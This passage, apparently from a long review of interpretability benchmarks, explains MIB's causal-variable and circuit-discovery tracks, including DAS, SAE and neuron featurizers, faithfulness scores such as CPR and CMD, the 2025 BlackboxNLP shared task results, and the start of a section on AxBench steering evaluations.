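| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Colour questions | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |
| RAVEL | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 | none listed |

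Researchers can try ideas on the public test set. To get a score on the private one, they upload a trained featurizer, its inverse, the features they believe hold the variable, and code that picks which token to intervene on. The organisers run the interventions and publish the result on a leaderboard.

The hold-out is strongest for IOI. Mueller and colleagues divided the sentence templates, first names, objects and places into four separate groups, one for each split, so a feature that works on the private test can't depend on particular names or phrasings from the training data. All the sentences still describe one person giving something to another, though.

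They describe no such separation for the other tasks. The arithmetic prompts all come from one list of number pairs and the same six phrasings. There are only 50 private colour questions, and they repeat the format of the public ones. The ARC questions vary more in content, but they all share one layout. On these tasks, a good private score shows that a feature works on new examples of a familiar kind.

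Interpretability researchers had hardly studied two of the benchmark's tasks, the colour and ARC questions, so probably no one designed DAS or SAEs to do well on them. The hypothesis being tested was less new, since earlier work had proposed similar accounts of how models answer multiple-choice questions.

### The position of an answer and its letter

A causal variable is an intermediate value in an algorithm that a researcher proposes to describe what the model does. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues propose an algorithm in which the model first computes the position of the right option, a number from 1 to 4, and then looks up the letter printed at that position. The position and the letter are the two causal variables.

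In ordinary questions the two always go together, because the third option always has the letter C. To separate them, the counterfactual inputs change the letters as well as the order:

| | Options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. pink | D (position 4) |
| Counterfactual input | E. gray, Z. black, F. pink, L. white | F (position 3) |

Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain feature holds the position. She tests this with an interchange intervention:

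1. She runs the model on the counterfactual input and stores the value of the feature.
2. She runs it on the original prompt and overwrites the feature with the stored value.
3. She does the same in the proposed algorithm, setting the position to 3. The algorithm looks up the third letter in the original prompt and returns C.
4. She compares the two outputs. If the model also answers C, the swap counts as a success.

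If the model answers F instead, the feature carried the letter. If it still answers D, the swap had no effect.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = share of prompt pairs for which the model's output after the swap equals the algorithm's output after the same swap

Mueller and colleagues drop every example in which the model gets the original prompt or a counterfactual input wrong, so the scores reflect only how the model produces correct answers. This removes a lot of data for Qwen, which gives the right letter for only 52% of the colour questions with random letters.

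Some pairs are less informative than the one above. If the counterfactual input changes only the order of the options, both hypotheses predict the same answer. If it changes only the letters, swapping the position should leave the answer unchanged, so an edit with no effect passes. If the three kinds of pair count equally, such an edit would score about 33 for the position and close to zero for the letter, so a given score is less impressive for the position.

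At each layer, they tried a few tokens and kept the one with the highest score. They report the mean score over all layers and the score at the best layer. Even a perfect method need not average 100, because a model may compute the variable halfway through and discard it later. The best layer's score is the highest of many attempts, so chance raises it a little, especially on a test with 50 questions.

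### Scores by task and model

The comparison includes five methods. DAS learns its own directions from interventions, as it did on RAVEL. Three others use DBM to learn a mask that selects which existing features to swap (single neurons, principal components or SAE entries). The SAEs come from the public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The fifth method swaps the whole activation.

The table gives IIA percentages from the final version of the paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. The first number is the mean over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

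| Task and variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | PCA | SAE | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy, position | Gemma | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| | Llama | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| ARC Easy, letter | Gemma | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| | Llama | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Colour questions, position | Gemma | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
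| | Llama | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| | Qwen | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 49 (99) |
| Colour questions, letter | Gemma | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| | Llama | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| | Qwen | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 35 (99) |
| Addition, carry | Gemma | 56 (69) | 42 (56) | 39 (56) | 42 (56) | 27 (34) |
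| | Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| RAVEL, continent | Gemma | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| | Llama | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| RAVEL, country | Gemma | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| | Llama | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| RAVEL, language | Gemma | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
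| | Llama | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS has the highest mean in every row. It leads on the little-studied questions as well as on RAVEL, so its advantage does not seem to come from having been developed on familiar tasks.

The letter is easy to transfer in the late layers, where swapping the whole activation scores 99 or 100, because the model is about to output the letter and the swap transfers everything. The position is a better test of a method, because the researcher has to transfer it without transferring the letter. On Gemma's ARC questions, DAS did this in 88% of cases at its best layer, compared with 74% for swapping the whole activation.

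The location of the two variables also supports the proposed algorithm. In Gemma, Mueller and colleagues found the position first at the token of the correct letter and then, from the middle layers on, at the last token of the prompt. The letter appeared at later layers than the position, as expected if the model uses the position to look up the letter.

The results for addition are much weaker. In 17 + 25, the units add to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. Replacing that carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, should make the model answer 32. Half of the counterfactual inputs always change the carry. The other half are random sums, about half of which leave it unchanged, so an edit with no effect would score about 25. Even DAS averages only 54 on Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a nonlinear form that none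 of these methods can isolate.

Gemma's scores for the carry are also uncertain. The final paper gives means of 56 for DAS and 42 for neurons, but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists 31 and 33, the same means as in Mueller and colleagues' first preprint. With those means, DAS would not lead on this task. The Llama scores are the same in both later papers.

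On RAVEL, half of the prompts ask for the attribute the swap should change and half ask for a different one, so an edit with no effect scores about 50, as it does on the original benchmark. Most mean scores for the country are within a few points of 50. The continent was easier to separate, and DAS had a mean score of 75 on it in both models.

IOI has a different score, because the proposed algorithm predicts a number and not a word. Earlier work had found four attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the probability of the repeated name. They carry two signals, which name it is and whether it came first or second in the sentence. Mueller and colleagues fitted a formula for how far the model prefers the right name, measured as a difference in logits (the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens):

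logit difference = 0.069 + 2.018 × (position signal) + 0.687 × (name signal)

Each signal is 1 normally and −1 if the swap has reversed it. A method does well if the model's logit difference after a swap is close to the prediction. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better. It has no row for SAEs because the paper reports no SAE results for this task.

| Method | Position | Name |
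|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Neurons | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| PCA | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole head outputs | 2.45 | 2.82 |

DAS again scores best, though its lead for the position is very small. All the errors are large compared with the effect of the name signal. A squared error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.44, while reversing the name signal should change the logit difference by only 1.37. The scores are useful for ranking methods, but they are weak evidence that any method has isolated the name. They also depend on knowing the right heads beforehand, so they don't measure how well a method would find them.

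### SAE features were no better than neurons

In the table's 16 comparisons between SAE entries and single neurons, the SAE had the lower mean in 15 and tied in the other, Gemma's carry. The gap was 6 to 14 points on the multiple-choice tasks and 1 to 4 points on RAVEL. At the best layer, the SAE scored higher only on Gemma's continent and language, by one point each. Mueller and colleagues' preprint noted an exception for Gemma's continent, where the SAE's mean was one point higher than the neurons', but this exception disappeared in the final version.

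This comparison is fairer to SAEs than the one in the original RAVEL study, which chose entries with a classifier. MIB selects SAE entries and neurons with the same procedure and supervision, so the difference must come from the features themselves or from how well the procedure works on them. Chaudhary and Geiger had found much the same on GPT-2 small with 40 cities. MIB extends the finding to larger models, newer SAEs and variables that the model computes while reading the prompt.

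A mask over SAE entries may be harder to train than one over neurons, because there are far more entries. That could matter for the colour questions, which have 110 training examples. It is a less convincing explanation for ARC, where the training set is about twenty times as large and the gap is just as wide.

The way the benchmark handles reconstruction error may also lower the SAE's score. Mueller and colleagues add the error from the original prompt back after each swap. That error contains any part of the variable that the dictionary fails to capture, so that part keeps its old value. This fits the results for the letter in Gemma, where the SAE scored at most 90 at its best layer, while swapping the whole activation scored 100. Imperfect feature selection could also produce this shortfall.

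Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for the best settings of any method, and they limit their conclusion to SAEs as featurizers for known causal variables. A researcher who already has a hypothesis and labelled pairs gains nothing from using these SAEs instead of plain neurons. The benchmark does not test whether an SAE can help a researcher find a hypothesis.

PCA did no better than neurons overall either, and did especially badly on the letter in the colour questions, perhaps because about 100 examples are too few to compute good components. DAS outperformed neurons, which suggests that directions across many neurons are the better unit of analysis. An SAE also provides such directions, but it learns them without reference to the task, so they may not match the variable.

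### Does DAS find the variable or create it?

DAS trains on the quantity that the benchmark measures. Its loss falls when the model gives the expected answer after a swap, and IIA counts how often that happens. Mueller and colleagues therefore find it unsurprising that DAS ranks first. The masks train on the same objective, but they can only select from existing features, whereas DAS can learn new ones.

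The more directions it can use, the more freedom it has. Mueller and colleagues allowed 16 for the position and the carry. For the letter, they allowed half of the residual stream, reasoning that token identities take up more dimensions. In Llama that is 2,048 directions of 4,096 numbers each, or about 8 million numbers, which they fitted on roughly 300 pairs of colour questions. The position scores are therefore better evidence of something already in the model than the letter scores are.

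The benchmark has several safeguards against misleadingly high scores. Methods are scored on new examples, so memorising the training pairs is not enough. The swapped values come from real inputs. The counterfactual inputs give competing variables different expected answers, so a feature for the letter can't be mistaken for one for the position. The featurizer must be invertible, so it can't discard part of the activation.

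The carry results also suggest that DAS cannot produce every effect it is trained to produce. It had 30,000 training examples and the same objective as on the other tasks, yet it reached only 65 at Llama's best layer. But CausalGym had shown that DAS can often learn to produce arbitrary answers unrelated to the sentence. None of MIB's five baselines measures how much of a score comes from this ability.

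The problem becomes much worse if the featurizer can be nonlinear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that an unrestricted featurizer can match any network perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. These include that different inputs produce different activations, and that the rest of the network can produce every possible output from some activation. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough featurizer can then carry out the algorithm itself, by identifying each input from its activation, assigning it whatever value the algorithm requires, and translating the edited result back into an activation that leads to the desired answer.

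Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that this can happen in practice. Using nonlinear featurizers, they reached an IIA of 100% on IOI with untrained language models that had random weights. They also got near-perfect matches for the smallest models in the Pythia family, which cannot do the task even after training. As training progressed, simpler featurizers were enough for a perfect match. This suggests that the featurizer's complexity carries information that IIA does not capture.

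Requiring an invertible featurizer does not solve the problem, because the proof uses invertible functions too. Testing on new examples may not solve it either, because a featurizer that has learned to compute the variable by itself may still generalise very well.

Allowing only linear functions avoids the result, and all of MIB's own baselines except the SAEs are linear. But this assumes that models store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that models encode some concepts nonlinearly. They argue that a linear method may miss such a concept, that an unrestricted one can find any concept anywhere, and that there is no principled way to choose a level of restriction in between.

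MIB accepts nonlinear featurizers, and in 2025 one team submitted two extensions of DAS. One added a small neural network during training, and the other only a simple nonlinear function. On Llama, Arad and colleagues report these means:

| Variable | DAS | Simple nonlinear function | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| RAVEL, country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| RAVEL, language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
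| Colour questions, position | 77 | – | 81 |
| Colour questions, letter | 94 | – | 95 |
| Addition, carry | 54 | 53 | – |

The gains on RAVEL are larger than DAS's lead over neurons. The more powerful version did no better than the simple one, which is some reason to doubt that flexibility alone explains the gains. The simple version also did not improve results for the carry, the one variable for which Mueller and colleagues had suggested a nonlinear representation.

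Arad and colleagues, who include four of MIB's authors, think researchers need more controls to tell from these scores whether a featurizer isolates a variable in the model or has learned the variable itself. They cite the work on random models and compare the problem to an older one with probes, which can memorise labels that the model does not represent. One such control would be to run the same featurizer on a model with random weights, where a high score could not come from anything the model had learned.

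## Finding which components perform a task: circuit scores and the 2025 shared task

A circuit is meant to contain all the components and connections that perform a task, from the prompt to the answer, whereas a causal variable is only one step in the computation. The components are usually attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a layer that process each token separately). A connection, or edge, carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. MIB's circuit track compares methods for finding these edges, using the tasks, models and private test sets described above.

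### Switching off everything else

If a circuit performs a task, the model should still be able to do the task when its other components receive the wrong information. For the prompt "The sum of 27 and 64 is:", whose answer is 91, that information could come from the counterfactual input "The sum of 42 and 29 is:", whose answer is 71.

1. The researcher runs the model on the counterfactual input and stores the output of every component.
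2. She runs it on the original prompt. The edges in the circuit carry their current values, and all other edges carry the stored ones.
3. She measures m, the logit of 91 minus the logit of 71.

Both prompts ask for a sum, so the stored values still contain that information. The circuit only has to include the edges that make the answer 91 instead of 71.

To get a score, Mueller and colleagues compare the circuit C with the full model N and with the empty circuit ∅, in which every edge carries its counterfactual value. They call the result faithfulness:

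f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Suppose m is 6 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 3.5 for the circuit. Then f = (3.5 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the difference between the empty circuit and the full model. A circuit with an f of 1 has the same m as the full model.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because some components make the right answer less likely. Earlier work on IOI, for example, found such attention heads in GPT-2 small. A circuit that leaves them out can make the right name more likely than the full model does.

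### One curve, two areas

Most methods give every edge an importance score and leave the researcher to decide how many edges to keep. One method may be better at 1% of the edges and another at 10%, so a comparison at a single size could favour either. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculate two areas from the resulting curve, where k is the share of edges kept:

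Circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫ f dk, the area under the curve (higher is better)

Circuit-model distance: CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk, the area between the curve and 1 (0 is best)

They approximate both areas with the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its ends. Here is an example with only four sizes:

| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
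|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Distance of f from 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

CPR = 0.1 × (0 + 0.6)/2 + 0.4 × (0.6 + 1.2)/2 + 0.5 × (1.2 + 1.0)/2 = 0.03 + 0.36 + 0.55 = 0.94

CMD = 0.1 × (1 + 0.4)/2 + 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.2)/2 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.07 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.24

If f never exceeded 1, CPR and CMD would always add up to 1, and one of them would be redundant. Here they add up to more than 1 because f is 1.2 at the third size. If that circuit matched the model exactly, with an f of 1.0, CMD would improve from 0.24 to 0.15, but CPR would fall from 0.94 to 0.85. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what lowers its performance.

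They also build different circuits for the two scores. For CPR, they keep the edges with the highest importance scores. For CMD, they keep those with the largest absolute importance scores, which include edges that strongly oppose the right answer. One method can therefore have a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on the same task, even though no single circuit has both scores.

Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. With the benchmark's ten circuit sizes, the circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges together determine 60% of the CPR, and those with 10% or less determine only 15%. A method that recovered nothing at sizes up to 2%, which a person could realistically inspect, could still have a low CMD of about 0.035 if it matched the model perfectly from 5% on.

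Random circuits score about 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD. A curve that stays at zero until half the edges are included and then rises to 1 for the full model would give these scores. A random half of a model's edges evidently preserves almost none of its preference for the right answer.

### Ways to score an edge

Activation patching measures the effect of each edge directly by setting that edge to its counterfactual value, running the rest of the model and recording the change in m. This requires a separate run for every edge, which takes too long for large models.

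Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. For an edge from component u to component v,

estimated effect = (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v

where a_u and a′_u are the outputs of u on the original and the counterfactual input, and ∂m/∂a_v is the slope of m with respect to the input of v. The estimate assumes that m changes along a straight line, and it is often inaccurate.

Integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduce this error by averaging the slope over several points between the two inputs. The "inputs" version blends the embeddings of the two prompts and runs the model on the result. The "activations" version blends the activations of each layer in turn, so the compute it needs grows with the number of layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced the inputs version, reports that this version did about as well as the slower activations version across six tasks.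 A simpler baseline using the original and counterfactual inputs did nearly as well, and the full method beat it on only one task.

Methods that learn a mask evaluate many edges together. One such method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), learns the probability that each edge belongs to the circuit. Its training loss is low when the model keeps few edges active but still gives nearly the same output as the full model.

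### Scores by task and model

The table lists CMD and then CPR on the public test sets. The last column shows results from applying integrated gradients to the individual neurons in a component's output instead of to edges.

| Task | Model | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations | Neurons, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.27 / 0.76 |
| | Qwen | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.20 / 0.29 |
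| | Gemma | 0.06 / 1.29 | 0.04 / 3.20 | 0.03 / 2.07 | 0.26 / 1.52 |
| | Llama | 0.01 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 2.08 | 0.01 / 1.60 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Arithmetic | Llama | 0.01 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.99 | 0.00 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.39 |
| Colour questions | Qwen | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.18 / 0.77 |
| | Gemma | 0.08 / 1.49 | 0.06 / 1.64 | 0.07 / 1.57 | 0.29 / 1.71 |
| | Llama | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.14 / 1.05 | 0.13 / 0.79 | 0.33 / 1.87 |
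| ARC Easy | Gemma | 0.04 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 1.53 | 0.04 / 1.70 | 0.28 / 1.53 |
| | Llama | 0.11 / 0.80 | 0.11 / 1.04 | 0.30 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.26 |
| ARC Challenge | Llama | 0.18 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.98 | 0.37 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.26 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the inputs version of EAP-IG is the best method on average for both scores. Its lead is clearest on CPR. On CMD, plain EAP matches or beats it in Llama on every task except arithmetic, where EAP is worse by 0.01.

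The methods did well on IOI and arithmetic in Llama but worse on the multiple-choice tasks, which researchers had rarely studied. Earlier work may have tuned the methods to familiar problems. The difference may just as well come from how Llama answers multiple-choice questions, since the inputs version has nearly the same CMD on all three of Gemma's tasks.

Circuits made of neurons have a poor CMD throughout. The benchmark measures size in edges and counts each neuron as a fraction of all the edges that leave its component, so these circuits reach the size limit quickly. They still have the highest CPR on the colour questions in Gemma and Llama, which shows how much the ranking can depend on the choice of score.

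UGS has a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in both GPT-2 and Qwen, matching or nearly matching the best methods. Its CPR is only 0.97 in GPT-2 and 0.98 in Qwen, but a method that copied the model perfectly at every circuit size would have a CPR of exactly 1.

Direct activation patching did best on IOI in GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.30, but had a CMD of 0.49 on the same task in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests edges one at a time, and those results may not predict the effect of disabling thousands of edges together.

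Scores here also depend on how well the method matches the test. When Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with average activations instead of counterfactual ones, its CMD on IOI in GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29. They had expected this because the benchmark disables edges by substituting counterfactual values.

Most results barely changed on the private test sets. On IOI, which has the strictest hold-out, the inputs version had a CPR of 1.89 in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 on the public set. On ARC Challenge, however, its CPR fell from 0.98 to 0.31, close to the random level, while its CMD stayed at 0.22. The CPR of the other two edge methods in the table fell similarly. The circuits of helpful edges may have failed on unseen questions, but an evaluation error could also explain such a large drop in only one of the two scores.

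### A model with a known circuit

Faithfulness measures what a circuit does, not whether it contains the right edges. Nobody knows the right edges in an ordinary model, so Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer to contain a chosen circuit. They followed InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024), a collection of such models, and used interchange interventions during training to make particular components play particular roles. The model has six layers with four attention heads each, and it completes IOI sentences with a simplified version of the circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2 small.

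Here the score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit has a higher importance score than a randomly chosen edge outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Unlike faithfulness, AUROC penalises a method for missing edges in the true circuit that the model doesn't need.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 |
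|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Direct activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The two rankings disagree. Direct patching has the lowest CMD in GPT-2 but did worse than guessing on the known circuit, while EAP with average activations ranks near the bottom in GPT-2 and second on the known circuit. Because the columns come from different models, the disagreement does not show that the faithful circuits in GPT-2 are wrong, only that a method's faithfulness on one model poorly predicts whether it will recover the true edges of another. The known circuit is one small example, and random scores were 0.06 below 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths among the leading methods mean little.

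A more direct test would compare faithfulness scores with the true circuit in the same model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses circuits from InterpBench to test whether a score can rank the worse of two circuits of the same size higher. If it can, a better search method will not help, because the researcher will still select the wrong circuit.

### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, ran a shared task that invited researchers to submit methods to both tracks of the MIB benchmark. The organisers, Arad and colleagues, received eight methods from three teams for circuits and two from one team for causal variables. One of the circuit teams included four of MIB's authors, two of whom also helped to organise the task.

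Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods, on the theory that each has its own biases. Their parallel ensemble averages the importance scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns a mask. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

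Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored edges with EAP-IG but changed how they used the scores to select edges. They recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose effect was not reliably positive or negative. In GPT-2 on IOI, 9.1% of the edges changed sign between samples. They also reserved a share of each circuit for helpful edges, and replaced the usual step-by-step selection with an optimiser that finds the connected circuit with the highest total score.

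A third paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), scored entire paths from input to output instead of single edges. Its method recovered the circuit that earlier work had described for IOI.

All three teams submitted circuits for the same three combinations of model and task. The table shows CPR on the private test sets.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, colour questions |
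|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs (baseline) | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Whole paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Only the hybrid beat the baseline on all three. Its average CPR was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for the baseline, and about three quarters of this gain came from GPT-2. Its average CMD was 0.03, the same as the baseline's, so the hybrid found edges that favour the right answer more strongly but did not reproduce the model's behaviour more closely. Whole paths worked well in GPT-2 but were not much better than random on IOI in Qwen.

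The improvement on the colour questions is doubtful. The private set has only 50 of them, and the baseline is uncertain because Mondorf and colleagues report 1.15 and Mueller and colleagues report 1.61. If the higher value is correct, no entry beat the baseline on this task.

Nikankin and colleagues also submitted circuits for larger models. Compared with the private baselines in Mueller and colleagues' paper, CPR rose from 2.04 to 2.39 on IOI in Llama and from 1.53 to 1.63 on ARC Easy in Gemma, but did not improve on IOI in Gemma. CMD was within 0.01 of the baseline except on the colour questions in Llama, where it was 0.45, compared with a baseline of 0.14.

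Nikankin and colleagues' own tests on the public data were similarly mixed. They compared their best combination for each score with step-by-step selection on six pairs of model and task, and each combination did better on four. The largest improvement in CMD was 0.0026. The optimiser found circuits with much higher total scores, but these were hardly more faithful. They take this as a sign that the importance scores are inaccurate, which would limit the gains from better selection.

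Reruns of the baseline differed by more than most of these gains. For EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2, Nikankin and colleagues measured a public CPR of 2.49, while Mueller and colleagues had reported 1.85. The hybrid ensemble scored 2.23 on the same test set, between these two baseline scores. The selection step may explain part of the difference, because Mueller and colleagues usually just took the top edges. Mondorf and colleagues also could not exactly reproduce the published baselines. A fair comparison therefore requires running both methods with the same code.

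Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the ranking depends on which score is used. They did not compare running times. Ensembles gave the most promising results for CPR, but nobody entered them for arithmetic, ARC or the two larger models.

Hirlimann and colleagues were the only team in the track on causal variables. They submitted the two nonlinear extensions of DAS described above. The simple nonlinear function is tanh, which maps every value into the range from −1 to 1. The gains in Qwen were smaller than those on RAVEL in Llama. Tanh alone raised the mean score for the letter in the colour questions from 86 to 90 but left the score for the position at 78. The small network raised the position score to 81.

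Nonlinear featurizers can also make it harder to locate a variable. In a small network that detects whether pairs of objects are equal, Sutter and colleagues found that linear featurizers fitted some layers much better than others, but the difference disappeared with nonlinear ones. However, Hirlimann and colleagues saw gains beyond the weak layers, with the score for RAVEL's country attribute rising from 64 to 79 at Llama's best layer.

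### Circuit research in 2026

The leaderboard stayed open, and later papers have used the benchmark's prompts and scores. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) finds circuits from the geometry of answer tokens and reports CPR and CMD similar to those of EAP and EAP-IG on IOI and multiple-choice questions. Its scores cannot be compared with those above. For GPT-2, it reports EAP-IG CPRs of 0.97 and 0.95 on its two tasks, and CPR and CMD add up to 1 on both. As in the worked example, that happens when f does not exceed 1, whereas the CPR of 1.85 in the original results requires an f well above 1.

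Other work addresses the narrow range of tasks. Attribution methods need pairs of original and counterfactual prompts, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) argues that the field relies on a few standard tasks because such pairs are hard to write. The toolkit uses templates to generate them from ordinary datasets. *MechRL* (2026) points out that existing methods start afresh for each new behaviour. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove edges while keeping the circuit faithful, aiming to apply the same agent to behaviours it was not trained on. MIB does not test this kind of transfer, because it holds out examples of a task and lets every method search for a new circuit on each task.

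### One circuit or several

A high score on one task's prompts does not show that the circuit is a single mechanism, or that it explains the same behaviour on other prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested both assumptions with EAP-IG, measuring the faithfulness of circuits that kept 5% of the edges.

They began by mixing two tasks that have little in common, addition and entity binding (recalling which object is in which box). In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes, while the box circuit had 0.60 on the boxes and 0.12 on addition. They then searched for a circuit on an equal mixture of both tasks and found one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in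 the box circuit and 2% in neither. The method had merged two mechanisms into one circuit, which was not apparent from its faithfulness.

The same can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in an IOI sentence or making it passive. They found a circuit for each variant on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 new prompts from its own variant and from related ones. Across three models, both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. For IOI, the most studied task, just 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways.

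A one-way transfer is ambiguous, because one circuit may contain the other. But some of the losses were large. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question but 0.27 when the prompt asked for the eighth object. Every sentence in MIB's private IOI set has two people and one gift, so a circuit can score well on it and still fail on sentences with three people.

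## Steering generated text: AxBench against prompting and fine-tuning

RAVEL and MIB mostly check an intervention against one expected answer, such as "Asia" or the letter C. But people who steer a model usually want to change a whole reply, for example to include a certain topic, and many different replies would be acceptable. AxBench therefore uses a language model to rate the replies. It also tests prompting and fine-tuning in the same way as the interpretability methods. Wu and colleagues built it because earlier steering benchmarks had covered only a few methods on very small tasks.

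### Concepts and training examples

Wu and colleagues copied AxBench's concepts from Neuronpedia in November 2024. Each concept is a description of an SAE entry from Gemma Scope, written by a language model, usually GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. The benchmark uses the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It covers layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model and layers 20 and 31 of the larger one, with 500 concepts for each layer. Roughly two thirds of the concepts concern ordinary text, and the rest concern programming or mathematics. Some are easy to picture, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment". Others, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", would be hard even for a human to write about.

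Taking the concept list from SAEs favours them in one respect, because every concept has a dictionary entry that supposedly represents it. A list from another source could include concepts for which the SAE has no entry.

The supervised methods use 144 examples per concept, which together cost less than a cent. For 72 of them, GPT-4o mini answered instructions in a way that worked the concept in, if possible without copying words from its description. The other 72 are replies unrelated to the concept, written by the Gemma model itself and drawn from a pool shared by all concepts.

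The two groups of replies differ in more than the concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the first group and Gemma wrote the second. For a programming concept, the replies in the first group also respond to programming instructions, while 70% of the instructions in the second group are about ordinary text. A direction that separates the groups may therefore partly represent programming in general, or GPT-4o mini's style. Fine-tuning uses only the first group, but it can also pick up GPT-4o mini's style.

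### What the test withholds

The supervised methods are trained on examples of every test concept, so only the instructions are new at test time. The training instructions come from Dolly-15K (general requests), a set of Python exercises and GSM8K (math word problems). The test instructions come from Alpaca-Eval, a separate collection for evaluating chat models. A good score shows that a direction fitted on one set of instructions also works on another. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), which reuses the benchmark's data and scoring, calls this a "held-in" test and reserves "held-out" for tests on concepts not seen in training.

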